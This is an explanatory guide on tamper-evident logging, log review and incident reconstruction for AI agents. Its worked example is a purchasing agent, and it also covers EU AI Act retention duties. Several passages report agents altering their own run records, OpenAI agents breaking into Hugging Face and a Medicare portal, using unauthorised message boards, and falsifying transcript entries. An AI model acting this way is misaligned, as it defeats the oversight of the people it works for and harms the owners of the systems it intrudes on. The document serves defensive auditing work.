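Qin, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found in the experiments for *LLM Agents Can Easily Tamper With Their Own Traces* that agents could alter the records of their own runs when they could reach them. Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that companies should treat the systems that record and display an agent's actions as security-critical infrastructure. He adds that current agents still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour, and that recent incidents left a lot of evidence in logs. But the precaution is cheap, and it also protects the log from a faulty program or an intruder who takes over the agent's account.

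The agent's software and the gateway send their entries to a separate log service, which adds them to the store. The service runs on another machine under another account, and the agent's account has no permission to change or delete stored entries. The agent's account also shouldn't be able to change the logging settings of the ERP system or the mailbox. Ideally, the person who administers the agent doesn't administer the log. A tester can log in with the agent's account, try to edit and delete a test entry, and confirm that both attempts fail.

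Even then, the agent's software can send a false entry, and the service will preserve it. The company can detect the error only by comparing the entry with a record that the agent didn't write.

### Four levels of integrity

Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a log on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Level | How it works | Remaining weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0: none | Nothing reveals a change | Anyone with write access can edit the log unnoticed |
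| 1: append-only | The store refuses to delete or reorder entries | An auditor has to trust the store and its administrator |
| 2: hash-chained | Each entry's hash depends on the one before | Whoever controls the store can recalculate the whole chain |
| 3: signed | The log service signs entries or batches with a secret key | Whoever has the key can sign a false history |

An ordinary database table is at level 0, even if only two administrators know the password. A company can reach level 1 with write-once storage, which accepts new files but doesn't let anyone change or delete them for a set period. This also blocks deletions that data-protection law may require.

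A higher-numbered level doesn't entirely replace the ones before it. Write-once storage prevents deletion, while a hash chain only reveals it afterwards, so a chain in a folder that anyone can empty protects against deletion less well than write-once storage without a chain. Signing each entry individually wouldn't reveal that somebody had removed one. Aegis, the gateway described earlier, both chains and signs its records.

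The signature's main advantage is that an outsider can check it without relying on the company's systems. The log service signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. The private key must stay off the agent's machine, or an intruder there could sign false entries.

### A chain of three entries

A hash chain uses one formula for every entry:

h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)

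Here e_i is the text of entry i, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || joins two pieces of text end to end. Each hash depends on the current entry and the previous hash, and therefore on every earlier entry. The first entry has no previous hash to use, so the chain starts from h_0, a fixed value that everyone knows.

Suppose the log holds three entries from the purchasing agent's run. The hashes below are invented and have four characters each, while real SHA-256 hashes have 64.

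| i | Entry e_i | Stored hash h_i | Hash after someone edits entry 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Agent reads the supplier's email | 4c1e | 4c1e |
| 2 | Agent moves the delivery date from 10 to 17 November | 9a07 | 61f2 |
| 3 | Agent replies to the supplier | d35b | 0be8 |

If someone changes "17 November" to "15 November" in entry 2, a checking program joins 4c1e to the altered text and calculates the hash 61f2. The log contains 9a07, so the program reports an error at entry 2. If the forger replaces 9a07 with 61f2, the error moves to entry 3, because hashing 61f2 with the third entry gives 0be8 instead of d35b. Once the forger replaces d35b with 0be8, the chain is consistent again, and only someone who kept the old final hash, d35b, elsewhere can tell that the log has changed.

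Cutting off the end is even easier. If the forger deletes entry 3 and its hash, the first two entries still form a valid chain ending in 9a07. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a log for AI agents in biology, notes that every beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a shortened log looks the same as one that was always short. BioFirewall's checking program can therefore compare the log with a final hash and entry count from an outside source. An auditor who has "3 entries, d35b" on file can see that the reply is missing.

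But if the agent also sent the reply to a second address and the software never logged it, all three hashes and the auditor's note would still be correct. The chain would have no gap because the event was never added to it, so hashing and signing cannot reveal the omission.

Tests with real systems are consistent with this. A short test in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a proposal for agents that work across organisations, detected altered entries and forged signatures but not the deletion of entries from the end. In *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. A plain hash chain revealed edits and deletions at nine of them. It missed changes to the last entry because each entry in their design stores only the hash of the one before it, and no entry followed the last. Combining every 100 entries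 into one additional hash revealed these changes in the test, but the researchers still require a copy on another machine in case an intruder removes the end of the log.

The more often the company makes the outside copy, the fewer entries an intruder can rewrite. If the log service sends the latest hash to the auditor every evening, an intruder can rewrite up to 10,000 entries during the day, compared with about 1,250 if it sends the hash every hour. Nothing can guarantee that entries written after an intruder has taken over the machine are true, because he can feed the recorder false events and get valid hashes for them.

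The check can also raise false alarms, because it fails unless every character matches the original. An export that reorders the fields or rounds a time will look like tampering. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this by using a format that allows only one way to write each entry.

### What the protection costs

Hashing takes almost no time. *Governed MCP* (2026) reports 0.73 microseconds for writing one chained record. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of about 48 microseconds for recording a complete event, compared with 20 for a plain log. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* reports about 174 microseconds for all the checks on one request. A microsecond is a millionth of a second, so these delays would not be noticeable beside a call to a language model.

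A gateway takes longer because it also checks the policy and sends the request over a connection. In a test of Aegis by Yuan and colleagues (2026), summarised by Nian and colleagues, the gateway added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 consecutive calls, 14.7 at the 95th percentile and 23.1 at the 99th. If the purchasing agent makes ten tool calls per run, the gateway adds about 83 milliseconds to a typical run. It would add more than 23.1 milliseconds to about 40 of the agent's 4,000 daily calls.

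Protected logs also need little storage. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, each protected event took 512 bytes, compared with 272 in the plain log. The example company's 3.65 million events a year would need about 1.9 gigabytes, though copies of emails and attachments could take up far more.

These measurements mostly come from one machine handling events one at a time, whereas a busy log has to handle simultaneous writes. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested what happens when several processes write to the same log file at once. The log had recorded every action when they came one at a time, but it lost 9.66% of records with two writers, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight, all without an error message. Making the processes take turns and immediately forcing each entry onto the disk reduced the loss to zero, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

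A purchasing agent would probably lose far fewer entries than a load test because it writes much less often, but its runs will sometimes overlap, and an investigator could need even a single lost entry. Two processes can also link their entries to the same predecessor in a hash chain, and the resulting break looks like tampering. Bindschaedler and colleagues prevent this by sending all events through a single writer that numbers them.

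Jing found two further problems that a company would notice only after some time. The program that read the log skipped damaged lines without reporting them, so an auditor could search an incomplete log and believe it was complete. A separate check should count the damaged lines. Searches also slowed down as the log grew. Finding a recent entry among 50,000 lines took about 164 milliseconds. Jing reduced this to less than 1 millisecond by making the program read backwards from the end, but finding the oldest entry still took 228 milliseconds. The purchasing agent writes 50,000 entries in five working days, so a gateway that looks up old approvals before each change needs a database with an index.

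### Is a public ledger worth it?

The outside copy of the latest hash can go to an auditor, into write-once storage at another company, or onto a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. Publishing the hash on a blockchain is called anchoring. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish a 32-byte hash for each batch of events and keep the events private.

The price depends mainly on the network. If one hash is published for every 100 events, the projected cost per 100,000 events is $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. For the example company, that comes to about $84 or $251,000 a year. Publishing one hash a day would cost less than a dollar a year on the cheaper network and about $2,500 on Ethereum. These figures assume fixed fees, but actual fees fluctuate.

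Anchoring the log to a blockchain doesn't seem to add much for a single manufacturer. The scheme's designers say a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for internal audits. If two companies have agreed on an auditor, the designers consider two alternatives potentially cheaper and simpler: a timestamping authority, which signs a hash together with the date, or a transparency log, which is a shared append-only record of hashes. The blockchain becomes useful when the parties to a dispute never agreed on anyone to trust.

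That could happen if the manufacturer's agent dealt directly with agents from dozens of suppliers, and one supplier suspected the manufacturer of keeping two versions of its log. Each version could be a valid chain, so checking only one wouldn't reveal the deception. In the researchers' test, comparing the second version with the published hashes exposed it every time. They compared anchoring only with logs that had no outside copy, so the test doesn't show that a blockchain works better than a timestamp. In the EU, a qualified electronic timestamp also carries a legal presumption that its date and time are accurate, which may be more useful in court.

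If the company loses the log entries, it can't recover them from the hash published on the ledger. The hash proves only that a log existed.

### Two gaps in Microsoft's logs

Companies can't add a hash chain to events that a vendor's product never reports. Two cases at Microsoft show that such gaps can last a long time and that customers may hear little about them.

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes read a file and returned its contents without the audit log recording the access. He was testing a product that relied on the log, and immediately reported the problem to Microsoft. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Microsoft rated the problem "important" and told him on 2 August that a full fix would arrive on 17 August. Microsoft declined to assign a CVE, the public reference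 number for a security flaw, because customers didn't need to install anything. On 14 August it told Korman that it had no plans to inform customers. He later learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of Zenity, had disclosed the same problem a year earlier.

This account is Korman's. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* gives the same dates but lists his article as its only report. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* provides independent evidence for the fix, describing a test in which the audit record again listed the files that Copilot had consulted. Most of the faulty records will have expired under Microsoft's 180-day default. A company that archived them should label them with a note that, before 18 August 2025, a missing entry doesn't prove that nobody read a file through Copilot.

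The other gap concerned Copilot Studio, the tool with which the example company built its agent. Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, reports that four kinds of administrative event were missing from the audit log, although Microsoft's documentation listed them. They were changes to an agent's authentication, changes to the logging of its conversations, sharing the agent with other users, and publishing a new version. Knowles works for Datadog, which sells monitoring software, and her timeline is unusually detailed:

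| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 29 August 2025 | Datadog notices the missing events |
| 2 September 2025 | Datadog reports them to Microsoft |
| 23 September 2025 | Microsoft rates the problem "important" |
| 5 October 2025 | Microsoft has fixed the logging by this date |
| 15 October 2025 | Datadog confirms that all four events appear |
| 13 November 2025 | Datadog reports that two of the four are missing again |
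| 16 December 2025 | Microsoft says another fix should arrive by 15 January |
| 16 January 2026 | Datadog finds that one of the two appears some of the time |
| 2 March 2026 | Microsoft says its engineers can't reproduce the problem |

The two unreliable events were the changes to authentication and to conversation logging. They are among the most important for an auditor because they determine who can use the agent and whether it leaves a record. Datadog still wasn't seeing them consistently when Knowles published her account on 10 March 2026. Microsoft couldn't reproduce the later failures, so something in Datadog's test environment may have contributed. But Microsoft had confirmed the original gap, and a customer who last tested in October would have had no reason to suspect the new one.

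### Testing with known actions

Datadog's method is simple enough for any company to copy. Its researchers created an agent, performed actions documented as producing log entries, and checked the log for those entries. After 30 minutes, only two related entries had appeared. Entries can reach Microsoft's log late, so the researchers waited 24 hours before concluding that the others were missing.

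For the purchasing agent, a tester could use an invented supplier and a test order, and write down the expected entries before starting:

| Test action | Expected in the agent log | Expected elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent reads a test email | The message ID | Mailbox record of the reading |
| Agent moves a delivery date by 7 days | Old and new date, success | ERP change document |
| Agent tries to move it by 14 days | Blocked attempt | Nothing |
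| Connection drops after the agent sends a change | Timeout and the check that follows | ERP change document, if the change arrived |
| Agent sends a reply | The message ID and every recipient | Mailbox record of the sending |
| Administrator publishes a new version | New configuration hash in the next run | Administrative event in Microsoft's log |

The tester should repeat the test regularly, perhaps once a month and after updates. The test should also have several runs write to the log at the same time, because a log that works for one run may lose entries when runs overlap.

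A single passed test doesn't prove much if the fault is intermittent. If a system logs an event only half the time, one test has a 50% chance of passing, and five tests have about a 3% chance of all passing. But if the system drops only one entry in ten, five tests will all pass 59% of the time, and the tester would need 29 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. For losses this rare, the company is better off checking the agent's real work.

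### Reconciling the daily counts

Every evening, a program can count the successful order changes in the agent log and compare the total with the number of change documents that the ERP system wrote for the agent's account. Both counts must cover the same hours, so timestamps must be converted if one system uses UTC and the other local time. The counts must also use the same unit, since one ERP change number can cover several fields.

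Suppose the agent log shows 412 changes and the ERP system 415. It would be natural to look for three missing entries, but the difference between two totals can hide errors that cancel out. The program should instead match the changes one by one, using the ERP change numbers in the agent log. It might find the following:

| Result of the matching | Agent log | ERP system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same change number in both | 411 | 411 |
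| Agent reported success, but the order already had that date, so the ERP system wrote no change document | 1 | 0 |
| Agent log shows a timeout, but the change took effect | 0 | 2 |
| Agent log lost the entry when two runs overlapped | 0 | 1 |
| Change under the agent's account that belongs to no run | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 412 | 415 |

Only two of the five discrepancies need urgent attention. The program can recognise the timeouts and the unchanged date by itself, because the agent log contains an entry for each. The other two are both ERP changes with no entry in the agent log, but the step numbers help to tell them apart. If a run on the same order jumps from step 8 to step 10, step 9 was probably lost from the log, and an engineer needs to find out why. If no run touched the order, somebody may have used the agent's password, and the security team should check where that login came from.

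The matching has to work in both directions. Besides completeness, auditors test for occurrence, or whether every recorded event really happened. *Hearsay* applies the same idea to the agent's own record of a run. One check looks for events in the outside log that are missing from the agent's record, and the other looks for entries in the agent's record that are missing from the outside log. The program needs a rule of 15 to 26 lines of code for each record format, and a list of exceptions for text that the agent's software may legitimately add.

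The comparison is only as reliable as the second record. Zhao requires a record that the agent doesn't write and that no relevant action can bypass. For order changes, this is the ERP system's own audit trail. For emails to suppliers, it could be the mail gateway's log, if the company blocks every other way of sending mail.

The results also determine what the company may claim. Under Zhao's rules, one proven exception contradicts a claim about all of an agent's actions, even if other records are missing. To support the claim, the company must show that the records cover every action and that each action conforms. If the company can neither support nor contradict the claim, it is undecidable. The manufacturer can't say that its agent log contained every order change that day, because one entry was lost, but it can say that it found the loss the same evening and restored the facts from the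 ERP trail.

Missing reads are still hard to detect because the ERP system usually keeps no record of reads. The company can compare the agent's own entries only with those of the gateway. If the agent read a price list through a connection that bypassed the gateway, and the agent's software didn't log the call, the two counts would match even though both omitted the read.

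## Reviewing logs and reconstructing an incident

Matching the agent log against the ERP trail can show that both contain the same 411 changes, but not whether the changes were correct. The agent could have moved the wrong order every time, and the two records would still match. To find such an error, someone has to compare the changes with what the supplier wrote.

### Who reviews the log

| Reviewer | What they look for | Example | When |
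| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Process owner, here the head of purchasing | Decisions that make no business sense | The agent moved the wrong order | Flagged runs daily, a sample every month |
| Security team | Stolen accounts, and outside text that steers the agent | A reply to an address that no supplier uses | Within minutes of an alert |
| Internal audit | Rules and reviews that don't work | Nobody did the monthly review in August | Once or twice a year |

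The head of purchasing is most likely to notice a bad decision, because she knows the suppliers and the parts. But she also signed the agent's mandate, so she may be reluctant to report that it works badly. Internal audit should therefore re-examine some of the runs she has approved.

An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine recommends a named owner for each kind of evidence, such as the agent's identity, its authorisations and the record of its runs. It also suggests that companies pick one consequential action an agent took in the previous week and try to show, using only existing records, which agent acted, what it was allowed to do, why the action was permitted and what influenced it. A company's first attempt will probably reveal a missing field or an expired password.

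### Alerts and rules over several events

Some events justify an alert on their own, such as a change under the agent's account that isn't part of any run, or an email to an unknown address. Alerts allow a fast response. Infosecurity Magazine describes a case in which monitoring at the UK AI Security Institute detected unusual data leaving a test system, and staff contained the incident within an hour.

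Too many alerts make review less effective. A rule that flags 1% of an AI purchasing agent's 10,000 daily events produces 100 alerts a day. At five minutes each, they would take a reviewer more than eight hours, and she would soon start closing them unread. Alerts make sense only for events that somebody would act on immediately.

Other faults consist of entries that each look normal. For example, an agent might move the same delivery date by seven days twice, a few days apart, and together the moves would exceed the ten-day limit. A program can catch this if it groups the changes by order number, adds up the days moved from the last date a person agreed to, and flags any total above ten. It would miss the pattern if it grouped changes by run ID, because the two moves belong to different runs, or if it looked back only 24 hours.

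Nian and colleagues give another example of such a rule, under which an agent that has read a certain class of data may not contact an outside system until the data has been sanitised. For the purchasing agent, the rule could flag any run that reads a supplier's bank details and later sends an email to someone other than that supplier. It would also flag some harmless runs in which the email didn't contain those details.

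### How many runs to sample

Rules find only the patterns that somebody thought of in advance. A random sample can reveal other faults, provided that they are common enough. If a fault affects a share p of all runs, the probability that n randomly chosen runs are all free of it is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, this probability has to fall to 5%, which gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

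If a fault occurs independently in 1% of runs, the reviewer needs to check 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, because ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) is 298.07. Dividing 3 by the fault rate gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember.

| Share of runs with the fault | Runs to review | Days of the agent's work, at 400 runs a day | Reading time at five minutes a run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
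| 5% | 59 | 0.15 | 5 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 0.75 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 7.5 | 250 hours |

A monthly sample of 299 runs is manageable, at about 14 runs or 70 minutes per working day, but 2,995 would need more than one full-time reviewer. The formula assumes that the sample is small compared with the total. When it isn't, fewer runs are needed. For a single day with 400 runs, four of them faulty, a sample of 211 is enough.

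If the reviewer overlooks half of the faulty runs, she needs to check 598 runs instead of 299. Even after 299 clean runs, the true fault rate could still be just under 1%, which at 146,000 runs a year means more than 1,400 faulty runs.

Random sampling is unlikely to catch a single event. If a forged email affects one of the month's 12,000 runs, a sample of 299 has a 2.5% chance of including that run. The reviewer can improve her chances by also sampling riskier runs, such as those with a blocked attempt or a new recipient. She should keep these results separate from the random sample, because the fault rate among riskier runs is a poor estimate of the rate among other runs.

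### Review by language models

A language model could read all 400 runs every day and pass the suspicious ones to a person. Suppose it flags 90% of faulty runs and 2% of sound ones. If 1% of runs are faulty, it flags about 12 a day, and nearly a third of these are real faults. If 0.1% are faulty, it flags about eight a day, and about one in 23 is a real fault. These rates are invented, and a company would have to measure its own.

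Investigators relied heavily on this kind of review after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, during a test of their hacking skills, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work of three researchers, two from the non-profit METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the non-profit Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

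The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Nobody could read that much in the six days available, so the researchers gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers didn't have time to read and use much of what some of its searches produced.

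The analysis was often wrong. The model overlooked a large amount of data for an early chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. It also invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR's main concern was that the model often accepted the agents' own view of what they were doing. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the analysis "very credulous" in a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a misleading description, and the model's report didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The researchers had a second instance review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since the other agents had approved the submission.

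METR also couldn't rule out that the model had misled the researchers on purpose, although they noticed no such case. They believe a human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in six days without AI.

The purchasing agent's runs are far easier to review. A run has 25 events, so a model can read all of it at once, and a buyer can check the result in minutes. Even with short runs, though, a reviewing model may be too credulous and believe an agent that writes "the buyer has agreed to this". Giving the model only the inputs and actions at first, without the agent's reasoning, might help, but METR didn't test this.

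Narrow questions seem to work better than broad ones. METR's early search for deception missed cases in which agents had falsified entries in their transcripts. A later search specifically for tampering found such entries in at least 96 transcripts but still missed some. For the purchasing agent, "does the order in the email match the order that changed?" is therefore a better question than "did the agent behave properly?"

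The model that reviews the logs should have no access to company systems, because it reads the same emails as the agent and could follow the same hidden instructions. It should cite the log entry behind each finding so that a program can check that the entry exists. To test the model, the company can also add faulty runs to the logs, for example 20 each month. If the model flags 18, it has found 90% of the planted faults. A person still has to sample the runs that the model did not flag, to look for kinds of faults that the test didn't include.

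### Access and missing evidence in the Hugging Face investigation

The researchers worked at OpenAI's offices during three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and according to The Indian Express they could study the agents' logs only there. They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, which could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

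The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the material came from the week of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's agents had used unauthorised message boards since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. Buck Shlegeris, head of Redwood Research, told The New York Times that the investigation had covered only a small part of the events and "arguably not even the most important parts". According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation, including of the causes in training, could take weeks or months.

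Even within that week, the first evidence was badly incomplete. OpenAI had selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test this selection, the researchers drew 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript each one came from. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers could trace only three of them. OpenAI later traced six with a more detailed search. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the selection held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

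For the last visit, OpenAI supplied the transcripts of every agent that a simple text search could identify as having used the message board. The researchers sampled another 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action and six more to a likely author. METR concludes that the agents in its final set produced "well over 95%" of the activity. One miss in 100 supports a figure only slightly above 95%, but it is still a clear improvement.

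A manufacturer that buys its agent could face the same restrictions if the important logs are on the vendor's systems. The manufacturer has much more bargaining power before an incident than after one, so the contract should specify which logs it may see, how quickly, whether it can copy them, and what the vendor may redact.

### The delay in the Medicare case

In June 2026, another OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when it gained unauthorised access to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Infosecurity Magazine dates the access to 18 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, puts it between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June. Both dates are probably right, since it was then still 18 June in UTC and San Francisco.

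| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent gains access to the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline | 88 |
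| 18 September | The agency is still checking its logs against OpenAI's account | 91 |

OpenAI found the incident while reviewing what Information Age describes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which it could do only because it still had the records. It told the government about four weeks later. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises and admits that it should have responded better.

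The Australian government had not noticed the access before the email arrived. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the investigation to examine why government systems had failed to detect it. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, but Services Australia needed its own logs to check this. If it had kept them for only 90 days, the entries from 19 June would have expired on 17 September, while it was still investigating.

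A company has to keep its logs long enough for problems to surface and be investigated. A wrong delivery date usually comes to light a few weeks later, when the part fails to arrive. A wrong price may go unnoticed until the annual audit, when an error from January can be more than a year old. The company should set the retention period for the slowest of these cases, because it can't know in advance which runs somebody will ask about.

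### Reconstructing a wrong purchase order

The following case is invented. On Monday 23 November 2026, a production order can't start because its seals haven't arrived. The ERP system shows them as due on 20 November under purchase order 4500074. The supplier says that it announced a delay six weeks ago and that the manufacturer confirmed the new date. The ERP trail for that purchase order contains no changes.

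An investigator can work through seven steps:

1. Preserve the records.
2. Collect the evidence from each system.
3. Align the clocks.
4. Put the events in order.
5. Separate what the agent read from what it did.
6. Find the authorisation.
7. State the gaps.

The investigator first stops the deletion of any record that could be relevant, using a legal hold if necessary. She copies the records, calculates a hash of each copy, and notes who made it and when. She asks the administrator not to update the agent, and saves its current configuration. Until she knows the cause, a buyer should approve every change before the agent makes it.

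She starts with the supplier's email, which arrived on 13 October, because the seals' order never changed and the ERP trail therefore has no change to trace. She searches the agent log for the email's message ID and finds run R-20261013-0088, in which the agent changed a different order, 4500071. She then collects the ERP change document for that order, the MES entry, the agent's reply and the gateway's record. She also asks the supplier for its copies of both emails, which don't depend on the manufacturer's systems.

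Before comparing the two logs, she converts the ERP system's time to UTC. The ERP system recorded the change at 09:41:16 local time, which was two hours ahead of UTC in October but is only one hour ahead in November. Using the November difference would make the change appear an hour too late. The correct conversion gives 07:41:16 UTC, yet the agent's software logged the ERP system's confirmation at 07:41:13. The system can't have confirmed the change before storing it, so the two clocks differ by at least three seconds. She keeps the original times next to the converted ones so that others can check her work.

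METR's transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them from moments when an agent saw the current time. In a test on known times, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the worst estimate was off by about nine hours.

To order the events, the investigator relies on step numbers within the run and on pairs of requests and replies between systems. Timestamps serve mainly as a check. She keeps the agent's inputs and actions in separate columns:

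| Time in the agent log (UTC) | What the agent read | What the agent did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 07:40:51 | The supplier's email: the seals due on 20 November will arrive on the 27th | |
| 07:41:05 | Two open orders, 4500071 and 4500074, both due on 20 November, with item numbers but no descriptions | Searched for the supplier's open orders |
| 07:41:12 | | Moved order 4500071 to 27 November |
| 07:41:13 | Success, ERP change number 993318 | |
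| 07:41:19 | Success, MES entry 56240 | Moved production order 7803 from 23 to 30 November |
| 07:41:26 | | Told the supplier: "We confirm 27 November for order 4500071" |

Order 4500071 is for motor shafts, which were not late. The agent had to choose between two orders, and nothing it had read, including the search tool's response, showed which one contained the seals. It still stated in its logged reasoning that 4500071 was the order for seals. Without the separate columns, she might think the agent had looked this up.

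The software correctly allowed the change without approval under mandate M-12 and rule D-4, because seven days is within the ten-day limit. The agent complied with the rule but changed the wrong order. The investigator retrieves the configuration in force on 13 October and finds no instruction to ask a buyer when several orders match. Responsibility therefore lies mainly with the people who wrote the instructions and tested the search tool, rather than with the buyer on duty.

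Her report also has to state what she couldn't establish. If the agent signs in as an application, its sign-in record expired after 30 days, on 12 November, and she can't independently confirm where the login came from. Stolen credentials are an unlikely explanation, because the agent log, the gateway and the ERP change number all match, but she should still mention the gap and how it affects her conclusion.

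She then searches for every other run in which the tool returned more than one order with the same date. The agent's reply may also have led the supplier to postpone the shafts, so a buyer should phone the supplier at once to ask for the original date.

### When the logs are missing

If the company had deleted the agent log, the investigator would still have the supplier's email, the reply and the change to order 4500071. She could guess that the agent had confused two orders. But she couldn't see the search result, so she wouldn't know that the tool had left out the descriptions, and the same mistake could happen again.

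Nian and colleagues tested an even worse case, in which only the agents' finished text survives. Their method uses the hidden statistical signals described earlier, and they tried it on groups of agents that worked in a chain, around a central agent or in a tree. It attributed 81.8% to 86.7% of the tokens to the right agent. The passages it identified overlapped with the true ones by 81.4% to 84.3%, and the order it inferred for the handovers between agents scored 0.912 to 0.949 for similarity to the true order.

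When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, accuracy fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%. That was still better than the other methods they tried, but it is too low for assigning blame. An investigator with missing logs may well lack the identifiers too. The method also requires the signals to be in the text when it is written, so it can't help with emails that an agent has already sent without them.

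Even when the method works, it recovers only which agent wrote each passage and in what order. The researchers acknowledge that it can't check whether an action complied with a policy, repair an altered record, or reconstruct which agents communicated with each other. For example, it might show that the purchasing agent rather than the planning agent wrote the confirmation to the supplier, but not which of them changed order 4500071, because a new date in an ERP field is too short to carry a signal.

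## How long the law requires logs to be kept

Whether the company in that case broke the law by deleting its agent log depends on what the agent does and what else the log contains. No EU law sets a single minimum retention period for AI agent logs. The AI Act sets one for some AI systems, and older laws on accounts, medicines and securities trading set periods for particular records, whether a person or a program produced them. The agent log is sometimes itself a record that the law requires the company to keep, but more often it is only evidence about such a record, and the company decides how long to keep it.

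### Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the AI Act

The logging duties in the EU AI Act cover only high-risk AI systems. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a law firm's copy of the text, lists three purposes that the log has to serve. An agent that allocates shifts illustrates them better than the purchasing agent:

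| Purpose | Example of what the log should reveal |
| --- | --- |
| Identifying risks and substantial modifications of the system | A new version gives older workers fewer shifts |
| Helping the provider monitor the system after its release | The same fault appears at several customers |
| Helping the deployer monitor the system in use | A supervisor has to correct the plan every Monday |

Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. For every other system, the log must make the system's functioning traceable to a degree that suits its purpose, and what that requires is open to argument. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak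 oversight. No court has confirmed this reading of the law. Still, a log that shows a supervisor's correction but not the plan she saw would be of little use for monitoring.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months (activeMind.legal, *Article 19*). Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers in nearly identical text (European Commission, *Article 26*). Other EU or national law can lengthen or shorten that period, and the Act mentions data-protection law in particular.

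Six months may be too short for some purposes. If an agent's ratings of workers feed into a yearly appraisal, a worker may dispute a March rating in December. A company that kept logs for only six months would have to explain the rating without the log, and would find it hard to argue that six months suited the purpose.

The six-month period is also slightly longer than 180 days, Microsoft's default for Copilot audit records. Six calendar months always have at least 181 days, so a company that relied on the default for a high-risk system would delete every record too early. For example, six months from 6 October 2026 end on 6 April 2027, while 180 days end on 4 April. The Act doesn't specify when the six months begin, but the natural starting point is when the system writes the entry.

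Providers and deployers have to keep only the logs "under their control", a term the Act doesn't define. A provider whose software runs entirely on the customer's servers may have no logs to keep, while a deployer whose agent runs in the vendor's cloud may be unable to access its logs. A deployer that can export the logs or choose their retention period probably has enough control for the duty to apply. A deployer that can do neither should contractually require the vendor to keep them.

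Banks, insurers and other financial institutions with governance duties under EU financial law keep the logs as part of the documentation that this law already requires. The retention periods for the financial sector then apply. For example, EU rules require investment firms to keep recorded communications about client orders for five years, or seven if the supervisory authority asks.

### Is the purchasing agent high-risk?

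An AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an independent conformity assessment. A system is also high-risk if its provider intends it for one of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including employment, critical infrastructure and access to essential services. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains how to apply both tests.

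Annex III doesn't list purchasing. The agent also reschedules production, but it has no safety function, unlike a program that stops a press when it detects a hand. Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) therefore don't apply to the agent in the example, so the AI Act sets no minimum period for keeping its log. The question is harder for a machine builder because the 2026 amendments to the Act also changed the EU Machinery Regulation (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

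Small changes to the agent's job can lead to a different answer. Most of the results below follow from examples in the Commission's draft:

| What the agent does | Likely classification | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moves delivery dates and production orders | Not high-risk | Annex III doesn't include this use |
| Checks the credit of suppliers that are companies | Not high-risk | The credit category covers only natural persons |
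| Picks freelance technicians by response time and past ratings | High-risk | Work-related relationships can include self-employed people |
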